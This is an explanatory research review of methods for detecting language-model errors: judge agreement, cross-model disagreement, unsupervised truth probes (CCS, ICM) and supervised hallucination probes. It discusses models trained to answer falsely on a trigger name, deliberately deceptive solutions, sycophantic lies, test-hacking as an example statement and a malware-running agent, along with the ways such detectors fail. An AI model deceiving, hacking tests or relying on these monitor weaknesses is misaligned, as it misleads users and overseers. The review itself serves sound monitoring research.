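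The product vᵢ × y is +1 when judge i is right and −1 when the judge is wrong, so its average is 2pᵢ − 1. Multiplying two judges' votes makes the unknown truth disappear, because y × y is always 1. By independence,

average of v₁v₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The left side needs no labels, since v₁v₂ is +1 when the judges agree and −1 when they disagree. Two judges give one equation with two unknowns, but three judges give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose the averages are 0.48 for judges 1 and 2, 0.32 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.24 for judges 2 and 3. (The judges then agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of outputs.) Multiplying the first two averages and dividing by the third leaves only judge 1:

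(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 2p₁ − 1 = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.9. Then 2p₂ − 1 = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, which gives p₂ = 0.8, and 2p₃ − 1 = 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, which gives p₃ = 0.7.

The three judges' votes can also be used to calculate the model's error rate, without knowing the judges' quality in advance or looking up any answers. If judge 1 approves 70% of the outputs, that judge's average vote is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. By symmetry, this equals 0.8 times the average of y, so the average of y is 0.5, which means that 75% of the outputs are correct and 25% are wrong.

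### Reversing every judge

The other square root of 0.64, −0.8, gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These fit the data equally well, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The estimated error rate also flips, to 75%, so the same votes could come from three good judges of a fairly reliable model or three terrible judges of an unreliable one.

The contrastive pairs that Li and colleagues studied have the same symmetry, because any hypothesis and its opposite fit the same pairs. When chains of these pairs link a group of statements, one unknown bit determines which statements in the group are true. Methods that search for a truth direction inside a model without using labels face a similar problem.

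The usual remedy is to assume that most judges do better than chance, which rules out the reversed solution. A few labels could also distinguish the two solutions. Judge 1 is either 90% or 10% accurate. If both are equally likely at first and the judge is right about three independently chosen outputs, the odds in favour of 90% become 9³, or 729 to 1. Some evidence about truth is necessary here, but much less than training a detector from scratch would take.

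The idea predates language models. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate clinicians' error rates from their reports on the same patients, without knowing any patient's true condition. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true conditions, uses it to estimate each clinician's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It allows different error rates for different true conditions, so it doesn't need symmetry, but it still assumes that the clinicians err independently. In 2016 Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang used related reasoning to estimate a trained model's error on new data without labels, which they called unsupervised risk estimation. They assumed that the input splits into three parts that are independent once the true answer is fixed.

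### Judges that share mistakes

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text, so their errors may not be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 349 models on one and 71 on the other. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% on the smaller leaderboard, where random choice among wrong options would give 33%. On the larger one it was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

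Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more in their errors. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for shared company and architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

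This figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two models err together, which is what matters for judges that only vote "correct" or "wrong". *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives some idea of that rate. All 37 models in the study failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions in the MMLU-Pro test. If the models were equally accurate and erred independently, each would have to be wrong about 89% of the time to produce that many shared failures. Random guessing on these ten-option questions would be wrong 90% of the time. A few of the 160 may have a mistake in the answer key, but more likely some questions are hard for every model. The independence assumption also rules that out, and the estimator can't distinguish a hard question from a shared misconception.

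*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger agreement on wrong answers. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. By comparison, a majority of 15 independent judges would be right in about 98% of cases even if each judge were right only 75% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which one.

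Shared errors do more damage when someone uses agreement to estimate accuracy, because the formula treats all agreement as a sign of skill. Suppose three judges vote on 1,000 outputs. On 200 of these, all three make the same mistake, perhaps because they learned the same misconception. On the other 800, each judge is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The real accuracy of each judge is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The average product of any two judges' votes is

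0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.712,

since the judges always agree on the 200 shared mistakes. The formula then gives 2p − 1 = √0.712 ≈ 0.84, and an estimated accuracy of 92%. In the extreme case, three copies of one model that always give the same vote would get an estimated accuracy of 100%, however bad the model was.

A better formula can't solve this, because the votes don't contain the missing information. If the 200 outputs in the example were instead easy ones that all three judges get right, the real accuracy would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92%. When half of the outputs in each group are correct, the votes have the same distribution as before, so no analysis of them can tell 72% accuracy from 92%. Assuming that most judges beat chance doesn't help, because they do in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires checking some of the unanimous verdicts against the truth.

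### Disagreement as a warning

Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, but disagreement can still expose errors that one model repeats. Tan and colleagues used a second model in this way, although their probe trained on labels. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, need only the text of the answers. They compute the similarity in meaning between pairs of answers and combine the results as follows:

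own variation = 1 − (average similarity among the model's own answers)

total uncertainty = 1 − (average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers)

cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − own variation.

If a model always answers "Murakami", its own variation is 0. If other models name other authors, and their answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to "Murakami", total uncertainty and cross-model disagreement are both 0.7. If the others also answer "Murakami" every time, all three numbers are 0 and the method gives no warning.

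The main experiments used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks that included question answering, translation and summaries. To keep the number of samples equal, the researchers compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. They focused on the 5% of answers for which the model's own samples varied least, where a consistency detector flags nothing. Within that group, cross-model disagreement was significantly higher for incorrect answers than for correct ones.

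Total uncertainty also ranked errors better than own variation did on all ten tasks, averaged over the five models. The AUROC was 0.15 higher on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and 0.13 higher on translation from German. The practical benefit was smaller. If a system declines to answer the 20% of HotpotQA questions with the highest uncertainty, its accuracy on the rest is 69.2% with total uncertainty and 66.2% with own variation. On TruthfulQA, accuracy was lower with total uncertainty, at 73.0% compared with 75.0%.

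As with semantic entropy, questions with several right answers cause false alarms, and the signal did poorly on summaries. It also did worse on tasks where different models could answer different questions correctly, because it cannot distinguish the only correct model of the five from the only incorrect one.

Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains on TruthfulQA and two other tasks to questions with several valid or differently worded answers. Shared misconceptions might also partly explain the TruthfulQA result, since the five models would not disagree about a myth they had all learned from the web. The researchers acknowledge that their method can underestimate uncertainty when the models have similar training data.

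They also tested two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which isn't far above guessing. Both models are now old. If newer models follow the pattern on the leaderboards, where more accurate models chose the same wrong answers more often, cross-model disagreement will probably miss a larger share of their errors.

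## Looking for truth in a model's internal states without labels

A model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, may reveal a misconception that comparing several models would miss because they all share it. Models learn to imitate what people write, true or not, so a model might output a false statement while its activations encode that the statement is false. A detector that could read this from the activations would catch some of the errors that a model repeats in every sample. Researchers call this approach unsupervised elicitation when it uses no correctness labels.

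### Models trained to give false answers on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether models that output wrong answers still represent the correct ones internally. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake if "Bob" appeared. In the addition questions, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high, so they would accept 24 + 31 = 65 and reject 24 + 31 = 55.

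The researchers then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, with correct labels, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best of these probes reached an average AUROC of 0.79 against the truth, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's answers. The ceiling was 0.87, set by a probe with correct labels on Alice's hard questions. Probes could therefore still largely read the correct answers while the model was giving Bob's. They worked best on the middle layers, since probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead.

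Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's contexts without any examples of them. They recorded how the probes at every layer scored Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question whose pattern of scores was unusual by comparison. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. But the method detects unfamiliar contexts rather than errors, so it can flag Bob's answers even when they are right. It also needs a set of cases in which someone already trusts the model.

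These experiments guarantee that there is a true answer to find in the model's internal states, because the researchers had trained the same model to answer correctly for Alice. They show that a model can still hold the true answer when it gives a false one, but not how often this happens in ordinary errors.

### Contrast-consistent search

The probes in those tests learned from labels. In 2022, Collin Burns and three co-authors had already proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find a similar probe without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

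Take the question "Did Haruki Murakami win the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?" The method makes two versions of it, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the model's activations at the end of each. It does this for many questions. It then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", because otherwise the most obvious difference between the two would be the last word. Finally, it looks for a probe that turns each version into a number between 0 and 1, which we can call p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

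loss = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term measures consistency. It is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could satisfy it by always returning 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller number towards zero.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
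| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The first two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. If a probe separates true from false perfectly, the reversed probe does too, and the loss can't determine which end of the scale means "true". The same ambiguity can make three good judges look like three terrible ones. Mallen and colleagues resolve it with labels, by reversing any probe whose AUROC on a labelled set is below 0.5. They cite Fabien Roger's finding that this step alone gives some probes with random weights a high AUROC, since reversing a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 gives one with 0.8.

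In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues raised the more serious objection that features other than truth satisfy the same loss. For example, a probe could return 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" if a question mentions a city, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is right. The same is true of any other yes-or-no property of a question. In practice, a probe can find only properties that the activations encode, and it will tend to find prominent ones. The researchers showed that when a prompt described a character's opinion, CCS could end up detecting whether an answer agreed with the character.

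The models with Alice and Bob had the same problem. When CCS trained only on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 75% for the best labelled probe. When it also trained on all the other questions, including Bob's, it recovered only 15%. This undermines the main reason to use such a method, which is that it can learn from cases nobody can label. The share recovered also depended on how the questions were worded. For one model, Mistral 7B, it fell from 67% to about zero when the questions were phrased in many ways instead of one, and rose to 52% when every phrasing ended with the same question about factual correctness.

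### Internal coherence maximization

A pair of contradictory answers constrains a probe very little. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) adds a much stronger constraint by requiring labels on many different questions to be consistent with one another. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true/false labels that the model can easily predict from one another, and then trains the model on those labels, without reading activations directly.

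Let D be a set of statements xᵢ with proposed labels yᵢ. Its score is

U(D) = α × (sum over i of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements)) − (number of logical conflicts).

The sum measures mutual predictability. To compute each term, the method shows the model all the other statements with their labels and measures the probability the model assigns to the remaining label. The number α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to the penalty for logical conflicts, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem that are both labelled "true". Without this penalty, a search may give every statement the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

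Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing statements. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether hacking software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Exactly one statement in each pair must be labelled "true", which leaves four possible labellings. Two of these favour good conduct in one pair and bad conduct in the other, for example honesty and test-hacking, so their labels predict each other badly. Of the other two, one favours good conduct in both pairs and one favours bad conduct in both. CCS couldn't choose between a labelling and its opposite, but ICM can, because the model has learned what "harmless" and "true" mean and assigns a higher probability to the labelling that favours good conduct.

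Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so the search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, it picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any conflict this causes. If the score rises, it keeps the change. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually drops. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start, but only 8% once T has fallen to 2. This lets the search move away from a poor set of labels early on. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on one benchmark dropped only moderately.

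The models were tested on four tasks. In GSM8K, they judged solutions to school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. In Alpaca, they chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. In the fourth task, they decided which of two blog posts was written by a man. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models on new examples after training on each kind of label.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Labels from outside the model |
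|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67% | 77% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA | 63% | 91% | 92% |
| Alpaca | 53% | 68% | 66% |
| Author's gender | not tested | 80% | 81% |

The outside labels are the benchmark's correct labels, except on Alpaca, where one person judged each pair. The CCS figures already use the better of the two directions and the best layer. People's estimated accuracy on the blog posts was only 60%, so there the method drew out an ability that human labellers could not have taught.

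The TruthfulQA result is good evidence for this section's hypothesis. Without training or examples, the same model was correct about 60% of the time, so it apparently had information about which claims were myths that didn't show in its direct answers. Wen and colleagues can't rule out that the benchmark's answers were in the model's training text, though they argue that the low initial accuracy makes this less worrying.

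In another test, Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose mistakes were random. Models given ICM's labels did better. The researchers suspect this is because the labels match the model's understanding of the task. If so, the remaining mistakes probably match its misunderstandings, and a detector trained on the labels would learn those misunderstandings too.

The method fails when the concept isn't already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. When told only to judge which poem was better, the model did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. Human labels also kept an advantage on two difficult test sets. The researchers trained reward models, which score outputs for later training, from Claude 4 Sonnet. Most scored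 close to chance on these test sets, but one trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time.

### Three stress tests

Benchmarks like these contain about as many true statements as false ones, every statement has a definite answer, and no other feature of the text stands out more than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these simplifications one at a time and tested CCS and several other methods, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. The other methods included a simpler probe that follows the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" versions differ most, and a probe trained on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

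They tested bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM, as a substitute that takes less compute. In bootstrapped prompting, a model labels some statements, receives those labels as examples, labels the statements again, and repeats this several times. Several of the same researchers had earlier found that the resulting labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

**Features more prominent than truth.** For each GSM8K problem, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. When Canavan and colleagues added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they instead added punctuation to one solution, the accuracy of most methods changed by at most 5 points, and when they changed its tense, by at most 2. The professor's opinion was as uninformative as the punctuation,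 but presumably much more prominent to the model.

The problem was worse with features that occur naturally. In the LIAR dataset, each political statement has two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except combinations of many probes produced labels that agreed better with political leaning. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. The methods may have failed on LIAR partly because a model of this size may often not encode whether a politician's claim is accurate, but a user who wanted truth labels would still get labels that better matched political leaning.

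**Unbalanced data.** Someone looking for rare errors will have mostly correct outputs to train on, which could in principle be a problem for CCS. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words. On GSM8K, CCS did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. When they were all incorrect, it did as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers because the same argument applies.

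A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands. Some came from an AI agent doing an ordinary task, and others from an agent that also downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It didn't use the unlabelled commands, so their imbalance couldn't affect it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67, less than the 0.75 that CCS could achieve with balanced data.

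**Questions without an answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in the middle. To measure this, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics:

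relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics) / Var(both sets mixed equally).

If correct solutions score 1, incorrect ones −1 and all political claims 0, this measure equals 100%. If the political claims are instead split evenly between 1 and −1, it equals 50%. Every method without labels for the task itself scored below 60%, including some that judged the mathematics well (AUROC above 0.8). At 60%, if both sets have the same average, the political scores are about 82% as spread out as the mathematical ones. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct.

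They tried two ways to fix these failures, but neither was reliable. The first was to combine up to 256 probes, in case truth was a feature other than the most prominent one. They weighted each probe either by its agreement with the rest or by its performance on the easy labelled statements. This helped on LIAR, where some combinations did not follow political leaning, but it didn't solve the problem of toxic comments. The second was to train a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. On the unbalanced commands, training on the easy labels alone worked better than any method that also used unlabelled data, so the unlabelled data seems to have done more harm than good.

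The tests did not include fine-tuning on the generated labels, which is how Wen and colleagues got their best-known results, and the model never reasoned in writing before it judged a statement. A newer model or a better consistency check might do well where these failed. But someone using such a method on a problem without labels would have no way to notice if it failed. Canavan and colleagues found the failures only by comparing the results with labels they had held back.

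### Whether coherent falsehoods are unlikely

There is a theoretical reply to all this. False beliefs tend to conflict with something, so a model trained on a vast amount of text should find a large set of true answers more coherent than a set containing lies. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, develop the most detailed version of this argument. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

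coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + ...

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to all the answers together. ICM's score is similar, except that the model predicts each answer from all the others instead of just the earlier ones.

The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set made by picking the most probable answer to each question. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a model has to name a sauce for burgers and a sauce for chips. It gives mayonnaise a probability of 30% for each food, mustard 35% for burgers, and ketchup 35% for chips. But people who put mayonnaise on one always put it on the other, so mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30%, while mustard with ketchup has only 17.5%. Choosing the most coherent set could likewise favour a true answer that looks slightly less likely than a myth, if the true answer fits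 better with the other answers.

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. They reply that coherence is measured by a pretrained model, which has absorbed so many facts that most coherent falsehoods start out less probable than the truth. They require the true answers to be more probable, as a set, than the average set drawn from the model. But this condition doesn't guarantee that the most coherent set is the true one. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.40 to a consistent set of false answers, 0.35 to the true set, and 0.01 to each of 25 muddled sets. Measured in bits (−log₂ of the probability), the true set scores about 1.5, well below the average of 2.7, so it meets the condition. A search for the most coherent set would still return the false one. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the evidence in a pretrained model is enough to single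 out the truth.

Their mathematical guarantee also depends on labels. It concerns a learner that balances coherence against accuracy on N randomly chosen labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N),

where G = log₂ e − 2 × (coherence of the true answers). Consider 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and suppose the model gives each true answer a probability of 0.9 once it has seen the earlier ones. Then G is about 305. For δ = 5%, the guarantee says nothing until N exceeds about 620, and it takes about 62,000 labelled examples to guarantee an accuracy of 90%. It would be easier to label all 1,000 questions. Real performance could be far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't justify trusting coherence without labels. Qiu and colleagues offer a heuristic argument that a pretrained model can stand in for the labelled examples, and they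 present that step as a conjecture.

Their experiments give the idea some support. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and also solutions that were deliberately wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them directly. But the honest solutions gained more probability when the model judged them together instead of separately. A weak model could therefore use coherence to detect deception that it otherwise missed. However, GPT-5 wrote these deceptions on request, and an honest mistake or a well-practised lie might be more coherent.

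In another experiment, a search for coherent answers raised a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 25% to 36%. On average, runs peaked at 46% before declining, but stopping at the peak would require labels to measure accuracy. Making answers more coherent can also change them in ways unrelated to truth. When Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly revised its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions to fit one another, it eventually explained photosynthesis in the style of emotional support. Qiu and colleagues chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly, and they measured style, not accuracy. Still, this kind of result would be expected if coherence favours the most prominent pattern, as in the stress tests.

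### What a model believes and what is true

Suppose a method solved all these problems and could read exactly which statements a model's activations encode as true. We can call these statements the model's beliefs, without assuming anything about consciousness. The method would catch every false statement that contradicted the model's beliefs, but it would miss every false statement that matched them. It would also raise a false alarm whenever the model said something true that contradicted its beliefs.

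The two-worlds argument applies to activations as well as outputs. A model whose training text ends before the 2023 literature prize has the same activations regardless of who won. Someone examining those activations might still find that the model encodes no definite answer, which would be a good reason to distrust a confident answer. But this requires distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, which the methods in the stress tests failed to do.

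Even in the experiments with Alice and Bob, the model's internal states didn't always contain much information about the correct answer. On the hardest questions about who wrote a given book, a probe with correct labels reached an AUROC of only 0.64, although the model was in the context where it had learned to answer correctly. Presumably it often didn't know the author. Mallen and colleagues state that their whole approach assumes the model is knowledgeable but its outputs are untrustworthy.

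Nobody has measured what share of ordinary errors are sincere, but Tan and colleagues' results offer a hint. They found that probes trained on labels catch repeated errors better when they are also given a second model's activations. Those activations evidently contained some information that the probes couldn't find in the first model's.

Mallen and colleagues point out that a belief reader can help even if it is no more accurate than the model's outputs or human judges, as long as its mistakes differ from theirs. For example, a doctor who is unsure about a drug interaction could learn something from seeing that the model's answer contradicts its activations. But if the answer comes from a study that was later retracted, and the training text contains only the original, the activations will agree with the answer, and only someone who knows about the retraction can catch the error.

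## Using labels to train a detector and to measure it

Someone who knows that a study was retracted can label an answer based on it as wrong. Developers can use such labels to train a detector or to measure how many errors it misses. Semantic entropy and similar methods don't need labels for training, but measuring how many errors they miss still requires either labels or strong assumptions, such as that judges err independently.

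### From labelled outputs to a probe

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network on labelled statements to detect a language model's errors from its activations. Researchers still compare new detectors with their method, SAPLMA. Many later probes are more complex, but *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) finds much of that complexity unnecessary. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights was enough on data that pair correct answers with wrong ones.

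Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes of this simple type in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had several models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. A different model with web search then labelled each name, date and citation as supported or fabricated, making some mistakes.

For every word fragment in an answer, the researchers recorded the activations h at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability that the fragment belongs to a fabricated item:

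p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))).

A total of 2 gives a probability p of 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to reduce a penalty, which is −ln p for a fabricated item and −ln(1 − p) for a supported one. When p is 0.88, the penalty is 0.13 if the item is fabricated and 2.13 if it is supported.

Often only part of an item is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so the probe scores each item by its highest-scoring fragment. Early in training, the penalty applies to every fragment, and it gradually shifts to the highest-scoring fragment in each item.

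The last step is to choose a threshold. Obeso and colleagues report results at the threshold where each detector wrongly flags 10% of supported items. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the probe caught 65% of fabricated items and semantic entropy caught 39%. The probe caught 72% when it was trained together with adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights.

Suppose a long answer contains 100 items, ten of them fabricated. The version with adapters would flag about seven of the fabricated items and nine of the 90 supported ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false. The researchers consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use. When they had models decline to answer whenever the probe gave a high score, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

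### Trained and label-free detectors on the same data

The table gives AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B. The label-free column shows the best of three scores: semantic entropy, perplexity, and the spread of probability over possible next words.

| Test set | Best label-free score | Probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
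| Trivia | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Labels helped most on long answers. On trivia, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of next-word probabilities scored 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the plain probe and 0.97 for the probe with adapters.

Some published comparisons measure something other than detection. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods on six datasets, four of which put the answer text in the prompt. On HaluEval, one of these four, a score that compared only the wording of the correct and false answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. The paper's own trained probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

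On HaluBench, where the model also wrote freely, that probe and SAPLMA both reached 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B, while no label-free method exceeded 0.68. This is good evidence for training on labels, but the wording-only score was 0.77 on the same benchmark, so part of the probes' success may come from how the wrong answers were phrased.

Labels didn't help on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents. Nearly every method, trained or not, scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The results table gives one trained probe 0.78, but the paper claims that none exceeded 0.57. The researchers' probe had to learn 49,164 weights from about 400 labelled answers. A shortage of labels might therefore explain its failure, although the same number of labels was enough on HaluBench.

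The advantage of labels is also smaller when the detector can't read activations. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) compared two label-free detectors with two trained ones that read only word probabilities. On trivia answers by Mistral Small 24B, the better trained detector had an AUROC of 0.82, and the better label-free one had 0.79.

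Sophisticated label-free methods may not outperform simple ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that measures based on answer length can do about as well as methods that estimate uncertainty. In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025), contrast-consistent search and another label-free method mostly did worse than asking the model whether a statement was true.

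### How many labels training takes

Probes can learn from fairly few labels. Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 labelled answers, and probes for three other models on only 2,000 answers each. With adapters, the probes trained on fewer answers reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on long factual answers, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for the main probes.

A detector that reads only text may need many more labels. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained DeBERTa, a text classifier, on growing shares of HaluEval. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

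| Labelled examples | F1 |
|---|---|
| 2,100 | 0.01 |
| 5,300 | 0.70 |
| about 10,500 | 0.82 |
| 21,000 | 0.95 |

With 2,100 examples the classifier caught almost no errors. A probe presumably needs fewer examples because the model's activations already contain much of what the probe has to learn. The paper concludes that about 5,000 labels are enough for a usable detector in a new field. That seems optimistic to me because HaluEval is the dataset on which wording alone separated true answers from false ones. The classifier may have learned how ChatGPT writes false answers on request, which wouldn't help it much in detecting ordinary mistakes.

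### New topics, models and kinds of error

The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained did no worse on medical questions, which were not in their training data. They also worked on mathematics, where answers often contained no names or dates to check. A probe trained on one model's answers worked almost as well on another's, with an AUROC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on the original model. All the probes did worse on answers by larger models, perhaps because a smaller model often lacks the information needed to determine whether a larger model's answer is right.

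Other researchers found much larger drops. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) trained two probe designs on each of three benchmarks. The probes' average F1 was about 0.72 on the benchmark used for training and 0.44 on the other two. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested their probe on HaluBench after training it on each of their six datasets. Training on HaluBench gave an AUROC of 0.80, and training on the others gave 0.73, 0.59, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31. The last three are worse than guessing, so those probes tended to rank correct answers as more suspect than errors. A developer would need labels from the new dataset to discover this.

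Detectors can also score lower on new data because the data is harder. The word-probability detectors trained on trivia fell from 0.82 to at best 0.65 on another set of questions, WebQuestions. The two label-free detectors, which were not trained, also fell, one from 0.79 to 0.59 and the other from 0.75 to 0.63.

Much seems to depend on what else changes along with the topic. The medical answers were long texts containing the same type of items as the training data, and they were labelled by the same procedure. Moving between benchmarks can also change the format of the answers and the definition of an error. Obeso and colleagues found that answer length matters as well. Probes trained on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however many short answers they were trained on. The gap was less than 0.05 when probes trained on long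 answers were tested on short ones.

Probes may also fail on a new kind of error. When trained on trivia instead of science questions, Tan and colleagues' probes for Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.02 of AUROC on inconsistent errors in science questions, but 0.06 on self-consistent ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any of five types of truth transferred well to the other four, but failed on sycophantic lies, which agree with the user. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers trained to use only a few activations used almost entirely different ones for different tasks.

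One remedy is to label examples of every kind of error. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, including the sycophantic lies. Azizian and colleagues had less success when they mixed probes and tasks, so this remedy may not always work. Someone also has to know which kinds of error to collect. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of many detectors, describes a general trade-off in which more labels often improve a detector's accuracy on familiar data but make it less portable.

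### Measuring the miss rate

A detector's miss rate is the share of errors it fails to flag. To measure it, developers need known errors, even if the detector was trained without labels. *Mycelium* also notes that label-free uncertainty scores typically need calibration before they can be used to set a threshold.

The calculation that used 299 correct outputs to rule out an error rate of 1% also works for a detector's misses, except that all 299 outputs have to be errors. If a detector missed 1% of errors, its chance of catching all of 299 randomly chosen errors would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If it catches all 299, a developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of errors.

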